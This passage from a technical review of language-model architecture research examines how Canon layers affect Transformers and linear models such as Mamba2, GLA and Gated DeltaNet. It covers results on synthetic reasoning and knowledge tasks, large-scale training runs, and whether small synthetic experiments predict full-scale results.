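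This works only if the model can tell the two traces apart. If w₁ is large for some entries of the list and small for others, the previous token shows up mainly in the entries where w₁ is large. Replacing each list with a single number would blend the tokens together, and Allen-Zhu reports that this can make a model worse. Random weights that are never trained already help noticeably.

A one-layer Transformer of width 16 learned to copy 500 tokens perfectly when it had a Canon layer. Without one, the Transformer needed a width of at least 128 or a second layer.

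Each block of a network can have up to four Canon layers: before the attention layer, inside it, before the feed-forward layer, and inside the feed-forward layer. Using all four adds less than 0.5% to the parameters of a model the size of GPT-2 small. However, in a simple implementation on a 1.3-billion-parameter Transformer, generating text took about 21% longer. The comparisons below give each design the same number of training steps, so they do not account for this extra time.

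### Effects on the Transformer

The largest gain from Canon layers is in reasoning depth. When Allen-Zhu trained models on Depo1 questions with up to eight hops, the plain Transformer scored close to zero even on four-hop questions, while the version with Canon layers answered more than half of the eight-hop questions correctly. On Depo2, with up to 16 hops, the plain Transformer failed completely, while the Canon version was highly accurate at 16 hops.

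Allen-Zhu describes this as two to four times the reasoning depth, since the plain Transformer can manage four hops if its training data goes no deeper. The ratio is rough because he tested only a few depths, up to 16.

On Brevo, the gain depends on the difficulty. With up to 70 items, the largest Transformer scores 92% with or without Canon layers. With up to 110 items, every size improves:

| Model | Plain Transformer | With Canon layers |
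|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, width 512 | 12% | 26% |
| 12 layers, width 512 | 40% | 54% |
| 8 layers, width 768 | 10% | 45% |
| 12 layers, width 768 | 53% | 65% |

The gain in breadth also seems to partly reflect a gain in depth. The 8-layer model of width 768 improved from 24% to 62% accuracy on questions with dependencies one level deep, and from 3% to 35% on those with dependencies five levels deep.

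Allen-Zhu estimates that Canon layers improve reasoning breadth by about 30%, because the model with them handles 90 items about as well as the model without them handles 70. The match is rough, since the two 12-layer models score 75% and 81% on 90 items with Canon layers, and 89% and 92% on 70 items without them.

Similarly, on Mano, a Transformer with Canon layers does as well on problems with 13 operations as it does without them on problems with 10. On Lano, the layers bring a measurable improvement, but the hardest grammar remains difficult.

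Canon layers also raise knowledge capacity by 10 to 15%. Llama-style Transformers use gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two sets of intermediate values. Gated layers help slightly with reasoning but learn facts more slowly than ordinary feed-forward layers. When each fact appears only 100 times in training, they store about 30% less, and adding Canon layers recovers about half of that loss.

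The loss is much greater in mixture-of-experts models. After 100 repetitions, a Transformer with 32 experts may have learned only a tenth as much as a dense one, and Canon layers again recover at least half of the lost capacity. Such models memorised far better in the phone-book experiments of Jelassi and colleagues. The number of repetitions may explain the difference, since each expert has few chances to learn a fact that appears rarely.

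Canon layers can replace most of a Transformer's usual information about word order. Attention alone does not account for the distance between tokens, so most Transformers use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Without rotary encoding, the Transformer scored close to zero on these tasks. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to this version, it matched the Transformer with both Canon layers and rotary encoding, except that it did slightly better on Depo and worse on Lano. The best combination used Canon layers and applied rotary encoding to only a quarter of the dimensions.

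Canon layers bring a large improvement even when the attention layer is left unchanged and they are used only in the other three places. This works better than a convolution placed only inside attention and without a residual connection, which is roughly what an earlier design called Primer used.

### Effects on linear models

Among the linear models, GLA gains the most from Canon layers. Its reasoning depth rises from one hop to four, its reasoning breadth doubles, and the length of the Mano problems it can solve more than doubles. With them, it matches or outperforms Mamba2, especially on Brevo. An optional convolution that GLA's developers later added to their code provides part of this gain, but Canon layers improve on that version too.

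Replacing Mamba2's own convolution with a full set of Canon layers helps mainly on Mano and Lano. Gated DeltaNet improves only slightly, perhaps because its rule for updating memory already does some of what Canon layers do.

GLA with Canon layers achieves most of the performance of the two newer designs with a simpler memory update. Allen-Zhu suggests that many recent refinements to linear models may largely reproduce local mixing. These refinements could still be worth using to save memory or increase speed, but researchers who credit a new update rule with better scores should check how much of the gain remains when every model has a convolution.

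A single task can similarly mislead. Mimetic initialisation sets a Mamba model's starting weights so that it learns recall more easily and handles long inputs better. Allen-Zhu found that it did not help on his tasks and often made results worse.

### Learning hard cases from easier ones

Recall alone cannot explain the gain in reasoning depth. A Canon layer saves at most one attention layer in recall, and one extra layer would not take a model from 4 hops to 16. On Depo2, a Canon layer also doesn't reach far enough to span a link.

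Allen-Zhu attributes the gain to faster learning. Because models learn Depo one hop at a time, the lower layers have to keep changing while the upper layers learn the harder questions.

Suppose a researcher freezes a model that has learned to answer two-hop questions and trains new layers on top to answer three-hop questions. This kind of training fails in practice, even though the enlarged network could represent the solution. The frozen layers keep only what a two-hop answer requires, and may have discarded something the third hop needs, such as which item the question was about. If all the layers train together, errors on three-hop questions also change the lower layers, which learn to keep the missing information.

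Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier studied this effect, which they call backward feature correction, in networks that do not process sequences. In a language model, the missing information may also belong at an earlier token, in which case the correction has to pass both down through the layers and back along the text. Attention can carry it back only after learning which tokens to attend to, whereas Canon layers connect neighbouring tokens from the start.

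The learning curves support this account. In some runs, Canon layers barely changed how fast the Transformer learned one-hop questions, but they helped it learn questions with two to 16 hops much faster. If the layers only improved recall, the Transformer should have learned one-hop questions faster too, although those questions may be too easy for a model with eight or more layers to show a difference.

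Allen-Zhu also tested Canon layers in just the first block, which recovered only a small fraction of the gain. The first block would have been enough if the layers only joined the tokens of a long name before the rest of the network processed it.

That result rules out the simplest alternative but does not establish the proposed mechanism, because Canon layers higher up could help in other ways. For example, the version without rotary encoding benefited least from a Canon layer in the first block, which Allen-Zhu explains by saying that such a model has to locate neighbouring tokens again in every layer. Helping with that step would improve the computation itself, apart from any effect on learning speed. Training the plain Transformer for much longer would be a more direct test, since Allen-Zhu expects that it could reach a similar accuracy with unlimited data and time.

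### The corrected ranking

With Canon layers in every model, the ranking looks quite different. The Transformer here uses rotary encoding on a quarter of its dimensions.

| Skill | First comparison | With Canon layers in every model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning depth (Depo) | Transformer first | Transformer far ahead, linear models about equal |
| Reasoning breadth (Brevo) | Gated DeltaNet and Transformer ahead | Gated DeltaNet level or slightly ahead, then Transformer and GLA, Mamba2 last |
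| Stored knowledge (Capo) | Mamba2 strong | Linear models about equal, roughly 40% above the Transformer |
| Calculating with stored facts (Mano) | Mamba2 far ahead | Mamba2, Transformer and Gated DeltaNet about equal, GLA last |
| Nested structure (Lano) | Transformer first | Transformer first, linear models about equal |

The first comparison was misleading about both Mamba2 and GLA. Mamba2's large lead over the Transformer on Mano has disappeared. GLA, which had done badly on most tasks, is now level with at least one of the newer linear models on every task except Mano.

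The remaining differences are mostly between the Transformer and the linear models as a group. The Transformer can follow about twice as many hops on Depo1 (eight versus four) and up to four times as many on Depo2 (16 versus four). The linear models gave meaningful results only when their training questions had at most four hops.

Allen-Zhu measured the linear models' 40% advantage in stored knowledge after only 100 repetitions of each fact, so the advantage may reflect how quickly they store facts rather than how many they can eventually hold.

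### Why linear models reason less deeply

A natural explanation for the shallow reasoning is that a memory of fixed size runs out of room. Allen-Zhu checks this by counting bits. A Depo2 input with 75 links contains 150 names, each chosen from at most 2,500 possibilities, so storing all of them takes at most

$$2 \times 75 \times \log_2 2500 \approx 1{,}693 \text{ bits}$$

A 12-layer Mamba2 of width 768 has a memory of 12 × 128 × 768 numbers, or about 1.2 million. It would only have to store one bit per 700 numbers, whereas a trained model's weights can hold about two bits each. Even a single-layer Mamba2 handles Depo well when every question has one hop.

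Allen-Zhu attributes the linear models' difficulty to errors in compressing the input and retrieving items from memory. When he trained 12-layer models on Depo2 questions with up to four hops, the linear models struggled to reach 99% accuracy on one or two hops even after long training, while the Transformers became almost perfect very quickly. Small errors add up over several hops. If the errors are independent, a model that follows each link correctly 95% of the time would answer only 44% of 16-hop questions correctly.

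Accumulated errors are probably not the whole explanation. In the first comparison, the largest Mamba2 answered 75% of two-hop questions correctly on the largest Depo2 cycles. If it had answered four-hop questions by making two two-hop jumps with independent errors, it would have scored 56%, but it scored 24%. Its four-hop accuracy was below the square of its two-hop accuracy in all 12 Depo2 settings. Mamba2 had apparently not fully learned to combine the jumps, which fits the account of slow learning in stages.

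Counting bits may also overstate how much of the memory is usable. Each Mamba2 layer in these experiments represents a key with 64 numbers, so at most 64 keys can be orthogonal, meaning completely separate from one another. The smallest of the three Depo2 settings goes up to 75 links. If each link has its own key, some keys must overlap, and reading out one value also returns a little of the others. Later layers may be able to remove this interference, but it is one possible cause of retrieval errors in a memory that has more than enough bits.

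### Looped models on the same tasks

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, the paper on the Ouro family of looped Transformers, used two of Allen-Zhu's tasks to test what looping improves. For one of them, Capo, it trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters and ran their layers either once or four times. Both versions stored about two bits per parameter, so looping did not increase knowledge capacity. The models saw each fact 1,000 times, so this result does not show whether looping changes how quickly a model learns rare facts.

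On Mano, looping made a large difference. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on problems with the maximum number of operations.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| 2 layers, run once | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, run six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, run four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
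| 6 layers, run once | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |

Looping always beats running the same layers once. Whether it also beats the 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, depends on the design. Three layers run four times do far better than the 12-layer model on 24 operations, but six layers run twice do no better on 24 and worse on 16.

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even on the same task. The 12-layer Transformer here solves 94% of problems with 16 operations, while Allen-Zhu's best plain Transformer solved 33%. The two groups trained their models differently, so architectures can be compared reliably only within one study.

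The Ouro paper also used a test from an earlier study, in which a model memorises facts written as ordinary sentences, such as "The instructor of A is B." To answer a question, the model had to combine three of these facts without writing out any intermediate steps. The paper trained six-layer models on 2.5% to 25% of all possible questions and tested them on the rest. The more times a model ran its layers, the fewer training questions it needed.

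They suggest that a looped model can learn one look-up procedure and reuse it in every loop, while an ordinary deep network has to learn similar procedures separately in different layers. They also prove that a one-layer looped Transformer can determine whether a path connects two points in a graph, using a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the path's length. Each loop can double the length of the paths found so far, so a 16-step path takes about four loops. The proof assumes that every token can attend to all the others, which is not true of ordinary language models. It also shows only what a looped Transformer can represent, not why it learns faster.

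These results agree with the experiments of Saunshi and colleagues on ordinary text, where looping helped with variable assignment but not with stored facts.

### Recall and state tracking in newer designs

Developers of new linear models more often use simpler tests. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) uses multi-query associative recall, in which a model must recall the values paired with several keys from earlier in the input. It compares a new linear-style design, which organises its summaries of earlier text into complementary hierarchies, with a one-sided version. At a memory load of K = 128, the average accuracies were as follows.

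| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.42% |
| Bilateral log-linear attention | 90.30% |
| Forward log-linear attention | 57.25% |
| Mamba-2 | 48.53% |

The final scores come from ten training seeds for each design, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain such gaps. The scores are consistent with Allen-Zhu's finding that Transformers retrieve more reliably, and they suggest that how a model organises its memory matters a great deal. They are harder to reconcile with his view that associative recall is too shallow for comparing architectures. Recall tasks may measure little of what additional layers contribute, but they clearly distinguish kinds of memory when there are enough items to remember.

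*Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) adds two tests of skills that Allen-Zhu's tasks do not isolate. In Palindrome, the model must reproduce a random sequence in reverse, which requires remembering the order of the items as well as the items. In Stack, the input adds items to several stacks and removes them, and the model must give the top item of a particular stack. This tests state tracking, the ability to update memory correctly as the input changes. The paper also trains its recall models on inputs of length 256 and tests them on inputs up to eight times as long, whereas Allen-Zhu deliberately avoids testing beyond the training length.

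State-tracking tasks can expose a weakness in a model's update rule. In Mamba2, each step multiplies the old memory by a factor between 0 and 1, so old information can fade but not change sign. *Mamba-3* (2026) allows the factor to be a complex number, which can rotate a value. A half-turn for every 1 in the input is enough to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. The paper lists this added expressiveness among its main improvements, alongside a more powerful update rule, and reports strong language modelling results for Mamba-3 both alone and in hybrids.

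Other developers keep some attention layers. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) extend Gated DeltaNet with finer control over what the memory forgets, and combine the resulting layers with full attention. Their model has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. With the same training recipe, it outperformed a version with only full attention on every task they evaluated and needed up to 75% less memory for stored keys and values.

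This fits Allen-Zhu's advice to use hybrids until linear models retrieve more accurately, although he left hybrids out of his own comparisons to isolate each component's effect. Some of the strongest models with public weights have since used hybrid designs. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, both released in 2026, each have 69 layers of the Kimi Linear type and 24 attention layers. The attention layers in K3 attend to the entire preceding text, while those in K3.1 Pro attend to at most 2,048 selected positions for each token but can select from all earlier tokens again at the next step.

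## Whether synthetic results hold in full-scale training

Synthetic tasks help researchers choose an architecture only if the one that does better on those tasks also does better after ordinary pretraining. A small model trained on synthetic tasks differs from a full-scale language model in size, training data and evaluation, and any of these differences could change how the architectures rank.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, describe two ways a substitute experiment can mislead. It lacks external validity if a real effect in the small setup disappears or reverses in the large one. It lacks construct validity if it measures something other than what it was meant to measure. They argue that small experiments alone cannot show whether their results hold at larger scales, so researchers have to train large models to check.

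### The 64 training runs

Allen-Zhu made this check in Part 4.2. Sixteen of the 64 runs compare the plain Transformer with a version that has Canon layers, which mix neighbouring tokens. He trained both versions with 1.3, 3 and 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, and the 1.3-billion size also on two trillion, using two learning rates for each setup. The other 48 runs cover the linear models Mamba2, GLA5 and GDN2, with and without extra Canon layers, at two or three learning rates. The linear models keep their built-in convolution in all of these runs.

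All the runs use the same collection of filtered and partly rewritten web text. Allen-Zhu first searched a wide range of learning rates, then trained each design at the best ones, so that a new component would not look better merely because the older design was badly tuned. The plain 8-billion-parameter Transformer was a strong baseline for Canon layers, averaging 62.6 on ten benchmarks. Nvidia reported 60.1 for a similar model trained on the same data for the same number of tokens.

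The linear models needed more adjustment, because their standard versions differ in memory size. If d is the model's width, each block stores 256d numbers in GLA, 384d in Gated DeltaNet and 512d in Mamba2, so differences in their results would partly reflect memory size. Allen-Zhu gave every design 256d numbers per block and divided the parameters within each block in the same way. For Mamba2, this meant replacing half of its layers with ordinary feed-forward layers, so his conclusions about Mamba2 apply to that altered version.

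GLA5 and GDN2 also have smaller output gates than the originals. The usual gate multiplies the layer's input by a matrix G with 2d² entries, a third of the layer's parameters. The new designs replace it with the product of two thin matrices:

$$G \;\rightarrow\; G_1 G_2, \qquad G_1 \in \mathbb{R}^{2d\times 16}, \quad G_2 \in \mathbb{R}^{16\times d}$$

At 8 billion parameters, this reduces the gates from 1.07 billion parameters to 6.55 million.

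### Canon layers in Transformers

The table gives the average over 13 benchmarks and the score on MMLU. Each task counts at the better of the two learning rates.

| Parameters and tokens | Average, plain | Average, with Canon | MMLU, plain | MMLU, with Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 45.5 | 46.8 |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 56.1 |
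| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, and Allen-Zhu did not repeat runs with different seeds. But in all four rows, both Canon runs had a higher average than both plain runs. If Canon layers made no difference and the runs were independent, this would happen with probability 1/6 in one row and 1/1,296 in all four. The runs share a seed and data order, so they are not fully independent, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

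The version with Canon layers also applies rotary position encoding to only a quarter of the dimensions. None of these runs tests the two changes separately, so the gains can be attributed only to the combination.

Allen-Zhu also expresses the gain as a saving in training data. If the plain model reaches its final MMLU accuracy after T tokens, and the model with Canon layers first reaches the same accuracy after t tokens, the saving is

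$$1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

This comes to 28% at 8 billion parameters, 32% at 3 billion, and 25% and 37% for the two budgets at 1.3 billion. He rounds the 8-billion figure to about 30%.

A lucky checkpoint could make the saving look too large, but smoothing the 8-billion-parameter curve hardly changes the result, giving a saving of 26% to 28%. Moving the target accuracy by a point in either direction gives 27% to 34%. At 1.3 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the same shift gives 21% to 46%. The method could also underestimate the saving, because the learning rate is still about a fifth of its peak at 72% of the way through training. A run planned to end there would have lowered it further, which usually improves a model.

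Canon layers make each training step slower, so they reduce training time by less than they reduce the number of tokens needed. The first implementation added about 13% to the time per step, so training on 30% fewer tokens would take about 21% less time. A newer implementation added 2% to 3% in tests on a 4-billion-parameter model.

### Canon layers in linear models

In the synthetic tasks, GLA with Canon layers roughly matched Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2. The table shows the large linear models' averages across 13 benchmarks, without and with Canon layers.

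| Model | 1.3 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLA5 | 56.9 → 59.7 | 63.0 → 64.2 | 67.6 → 68.0 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 → 59.4 | 63.7 → 64.2 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| Mamba2 | 58.1 → 58.1 | 62.4 → 63.6 | 67.3 → 67.2 |

GDN2 leads GLA5 at every size without Canon layers. Adding the layers brings the two within 0.3 points of each other and makes their training losses nearly the same, though GDN2 keeps a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. The smaller gap supports Allen-Zhu's earlier suggestion that the newer update rules mostly add local mixing, at least as far as standard benchmarks can measure.

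GLA5 with Canon layers also beats Mamba2 at every size. Canon layers are only part of the reason, since GLA5 without them was already slightly ahead at the two larger sizes.

The synthetic tasks also suggested that Canon layers would help GLA most and Mamba2 least. Training loss follows this order at every size and learning rate, but the benchmark averages follow it less closely. At 3 billion parameters, Mamba2 gains as much as GLA5 and more than GDN2, and at 8 billion the gains are too small to rank with confidence. The token saving for GLA5 falls from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion, so it might be small in a much larger model.

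Adding Canon layers to Mamba2 at 1.3 billion parameters lowered its MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1, which contradicts Allen-Zhu's claim in Part 4.1 that adding them to linear models never hurts. The model with Canon layers stayed 2 to 3 points behind throughout the second half of training, and Allen-Zhu accepts the decline as real. At 8 billion parameters, Canon layers also lowered GLA5's BabiLong score from 44.8 to 42.2, though that test is noisy.

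### The null result at academic scale

The same comparison had given very different results in Part 4.1, where Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Transformers performed about equally well with and without Canon layers, and most linear models with Canon layers scored close together. Only large differences were clear, such as GLA's weak performance without any convolution.

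Seed variation at this scale can easily hide a real gain of about one point. The later runs used better text and at least ten times as many tokens, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which change made the gain visible. A researcher who tested Canon layers only at academic scale might have discarded a component that later reduced the training tokens needed by over a quarter.

Removing the built-in convolution from Gated DeltaNet ruined its scores on two of the synthetic tasks, Mano and Lano, but hardly affected the model trained on real text at academic scale. The real-text experiment may again have been too noisy to show the effect, or the synthetic tasks may exaggerate the importance of the convolution. The larger runs don't show which explanation is right because every linear model in them keeps its convolution.

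### Which results were predictions

Allen-Zhu lists seven synthetic findings and compares them with results on real text at both scales. The table uses that list, with the last column adjusted for the exceptions above.

| Synthetic finding | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Gain in all four settings |
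| With Canon layers, less rotary encoding helps on longer inputs | Confirmed | Confirmed for the two changes together |
| Canon layers help GLA most, then Gated DeltaNet, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Clear in training loss, less so in benchmarks |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Within the noise | Confirmed on the benchmark average |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and Gated DeltaNet | Not visible | Only in unpublished runs |
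| Linear models retrieve less reliably | Gap visible | Gap persists |
| Linear models learn multi-hop reasoning more slowly | Every model near guessing | Almost every model near guessing |

The evidence that these findings were predictions is stronger for some than for others. The first version of Part 4.1, which reported that Canon layers improve Transformers, appeared in May 2025, and Allen-Zhu released the large Transformer models that July. But he added the Gated DeltaNet experiments to Part 4.1 only after a conference had accepted an earlier version, and the revised paper cites the large runs in which GLA matches Gated DeltaNet. Readers therefore cannot tell from the publications whether that prediction came before the result. The evidence is weaker still for the smaller output gate, because neither paper reports the synthetic experiments behind it.

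The synthetic tasks gave no estimate of the size of the token saving. Allen-Zhu also did not foresee the poor results on two-hop questions. He had expected 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens to be more than enough to answer such questions.

The last row matters most to the case for synthetic tasks but remains untested. König and colleagues point out that researchers cannot use small models to study an ability that appears only in large ones. Synthetic pretraining avoids this problem by using data rich enough for a small model to acquire the ability, but the resulting ranking of designs may not hold for web text. Nobody can check whether the synthetic ranking is right until several designs learn multi-hop reasoning from real text.

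### Evidence from other researchers

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, had already tried to predict large-scale results from synthetic tasks. Their suite, MAD, contains six tasks. In three, the model recalls values paired with earlier keys. One of these uses a plain list, another uses keys and values several tokens long, and the third has irrelevant tokens in between. The other three tasks are copying selected tokens in order, compressing a sequence into a single token, and memorising a fixed set of pairs.

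They tested 21 designs, each with only two blocks, and gave designs with a fixed memory the same amount of it. Each score is an average over several difficulty levels, using the best learning rate and weight decay. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on the Pile. For each design, they looked for the lowest loss it could reach with a given amount of computation C:

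$$\ell(C) = \min_{(N,D)\,:\,c(N,D)=C} L(N,D)$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and c(N, D) is the computation they require. The comparison is therefore fair between a design that favours small models and long training and one that favours large models and short training.

The main test used improved versions of Hyena, an attention-free design. Versions with higher MAD scores had lower perplexity at every compute budget. The same was true of improved versions of Mamba, but the relation was noisier between different families of designs. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity, perhaps because the designs hardly differed on it. Hybrids also scored higher on MAD than designs with a single type of layer, and hybrids with about 25% attention layers had the lowest perplexity when trained on real text.

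This is good evidence that synthetic scores can guide improvements within a family. But Poli and colleagues were trying to predict perplexity, so their success does not show that synthetic tasks reveal abilities that perplexity misses. The large-scale ranking also depended on how they represented the text. When models read single bytes instead of tokens, the Transformers had clearly higher perplexity than the alternatives, even those without attention. The scale was also modest. The best-known comparison used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per model, roughly 1/2,400 of the number used in one of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter runs.

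More recent work supports parts of the argument about local mixing. Mamba-3 drops the short convolution that earlier Mamba models had. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, its developers' blog post, explains that the new update rule applies a convolution implicitly, although the two are not exactly interchangeable. This fits Allen-Zhu's view of update rules. He also notes that two much larger open models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, have since added short convolutions. Adoption by other teams is encouraging but weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

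*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses the dimensions of a simplified Mamba model to derive how many facts it can recall. The predictions closely match experiments on synthetic data. Pretrained Mamba-2 models follow the same general trends, but the paper leaves open whether the exact laws apply to language modelling.

### Small models trained on real text

Researchers can also save money by training small models on ordinary text, which avoids the problem of artificial data, but extrapolating from small models to large ones is difficult. Lourie and colleagues fitted several curves of loss against model size, each to an independent set of runs with 128 runs per size, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near those sizes but spread apart at much larger ones. At large enough sizes, each curve's prediction depends almost entirely on its estimate of the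 lowest possible loss, which small models provide little information about.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used more than 20,000 runs to test whether small models can guide the choice of training data. With standard learning rates, the small models' ranking of data mixtures had a correlation below 0.75 with the large models' ranking. With much smaller learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. The study compared data rather than architectures, but it shows that a training setting can determine whether a small experiment predicts the result of a large one.

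Small models trained on web text work well for studying loss and common benchmark skills, while synthetic tasks are more useful for studying skills that such models do not acquire.

### Objections to synthetic evaluation

Allen-Zhu developed Canon layers using synthetic tasks he designed, so their success on those tasks could partly reflect his choice of tasks. The large runs address this concern for Canon layers, because other people wrote the 13 benchmarks, but not for the overall ranking of architectures. On the synthetic tasks, Transformers were far ahead in reasoning depth and linear models in stored knowledge. On the 13 benchmarks, the linear models GLA5 and GDN2 beat the Transformer at every size when all three had Canon layers. The storage task would have predicted this order, which makes sense if the benchmarks mostly test stored knowledge, but the reasoning task would have predicted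 the opposite. Synthetic scores can therefore predict results on a similar skill, but not how much each skill will count in a benchmark average.

Allen-Zhu made both the predictions and the large runs, which leaves room for choices that favour the predictions. He published the code, the training settings and the results of every large run, so others can look for such choices. He also released the weights of the 16 Transformers but not those of the 48 linear models, so checking the linear models would mean training them again. He used about a million GPU-hours on unpublished development runs for the linear models. An independent repetition at even one size would strengthen the evidence considerably.

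Results can also depend on the learning rate. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained more than 3,000 models on recall and copying tasks. Transformers solved the recall task at a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and almost perfectly within a narrow window. Arora and colleagues had used a grid of rates that could miss this window. With a finer grid, Mamba could recall items from sequences much longer than its width, so the memory limit suggested by earlier experiments was partly due to poor tuning.

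A synthetic ranking that puts linear models last could be seriously misleading if those models learn well only in a narrow range of learning rates. Allen-Zhu tried four learning rates on most synthetic tasks and could have missed such a range. This is less of a concern for his results than for a single experiment, because the linear models were weak at multi-hop reasoning in three designs, at several sizes and difficulty levels. They were also weak at retrieval in the large runs, where he had searched the learning rates more widely. Still, a finer search on the multi-hop task would take little compute and could change the size of the gap. Sensitivity to the learning rate is also a practical disadvantage, since a fine search is too expensive at full scale.

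Okpekpe and Orvieto also provide independent support for the idea behind Canon layers. A single-layer Transformer failed their recall task but solved it once they added a simple convolution. But Mamba still recalled well in their tests without its convolution, whereas Mamba2 without its convolution did much worse on Allen-Zhu's tasks. The results may be compatible, since the Mamba versions and the tasks both differ, but they are a reason not to judge a component by recall alone.

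Another objection is that the tasks exclude written-out reasoning, which today's strongest models depend on. For a model that writes down each step, the reliability of a single look-up may matter more than how many it can do internally. Allen-Zhu replies that later training works best when the base model already has the basic skills. In an earlier experiment he cites, a model pretrained only on correct mathematics solutions could learn to correct errors through fine-tuning only if the fine-tuning lasted about as long as pretraining. This result supports testing base models, but it concerns error correction rather than multi-hop look-ups. Allen-Zhu tested only base models, so his runs do not show whether a lead in latent reasoning remains after reinforcement learning.

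Skills may also interact when a model learns them together. Each synthetic model trains on only one task, while a language model must divide its capacity among thousands. The advantage of Canon layers and the retrieval weakness of linear models both still appeared when models learned many tasks at once. The effect sizes did not carry over in any obvious way, since a component that at least doubled reasoning depth in the synthetic tests added about one point to the benchmark average. For multi-hop reasoning, a more direct test would mix synthetic multi-hop examples into ordinary text and compare several designs. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining to improve reasoning, but his 64 runs do not include them.

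Finally, a design can overfit to one task. Mimetic initialisation, for example, improved recall in Mamba models but often harmed other skills. Allen-Zhu argues that researchers should test every change on a varied set of tasks. This makes overfitting harder, but if many groups used the same five tasks and kept only the designs that scored well, they could overfit to those too. New tasks that the designers have not seen and occasional large runs would guard against this.

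### Comparing the costs

A single synthetic run takes about 10 to 128 GPU-hours. Training on a trillion tokens takes about 7,000 GPU-hours for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 40,000 for one with 8 billion. Allen-Zhu estimates from these figures that a synthetic run uses 100 to 1,000 times less compute. He adds that the 1.2 million GPU-hours used for the 64 runs would be enough for 10,000 to 100,000 synthetic ones.

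One synthetic result is unreliable on its own, so a complete comparison needs many runs, which makes the advantage smaller. With four model sizes, three difficulty levels and four learning rates, each version of a task requires 48 runs per architecture. Two versions of Depo, two of Brevo, one of Lano, and Mano with two seeds add up to about 336 runs, not counting the knowledge task. At 10 to 128 GPU-hours each, they take roughly 3,400 to 43,000 GPU-hours. Training one linear design at all three large sizes, with two or three learning rates each, takes about 150,000. By this estimate, the large runs take between 3 and 45 times as many GPU-hours as the synthetic tests, and the gap is slightly wider after allowing for the large runs' faster GPUs.

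The lower price of each run still helps because researchers rarely need the full set for every question. They can remove one component at a time, repeat a surprising result with new seeds, or search learning rates finely enough to find a narrow range that works. Allen-Zhu, for example, tested Canon layers in different positions, with and without residual connections, and with fixed random weights. Each run of those tests would have cost about $100,000 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

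More synthetic runs give stronger evidence about which design learns a synthetic task faster, but not about whether that task resembles what a model has to learn from real text. It is therefore sensible to spend part of the budget on synthetic tasks to narrow down the candidates, and the rest on training the remaining few on real text at several sizes, alongside a well-tuned version of the existing design.
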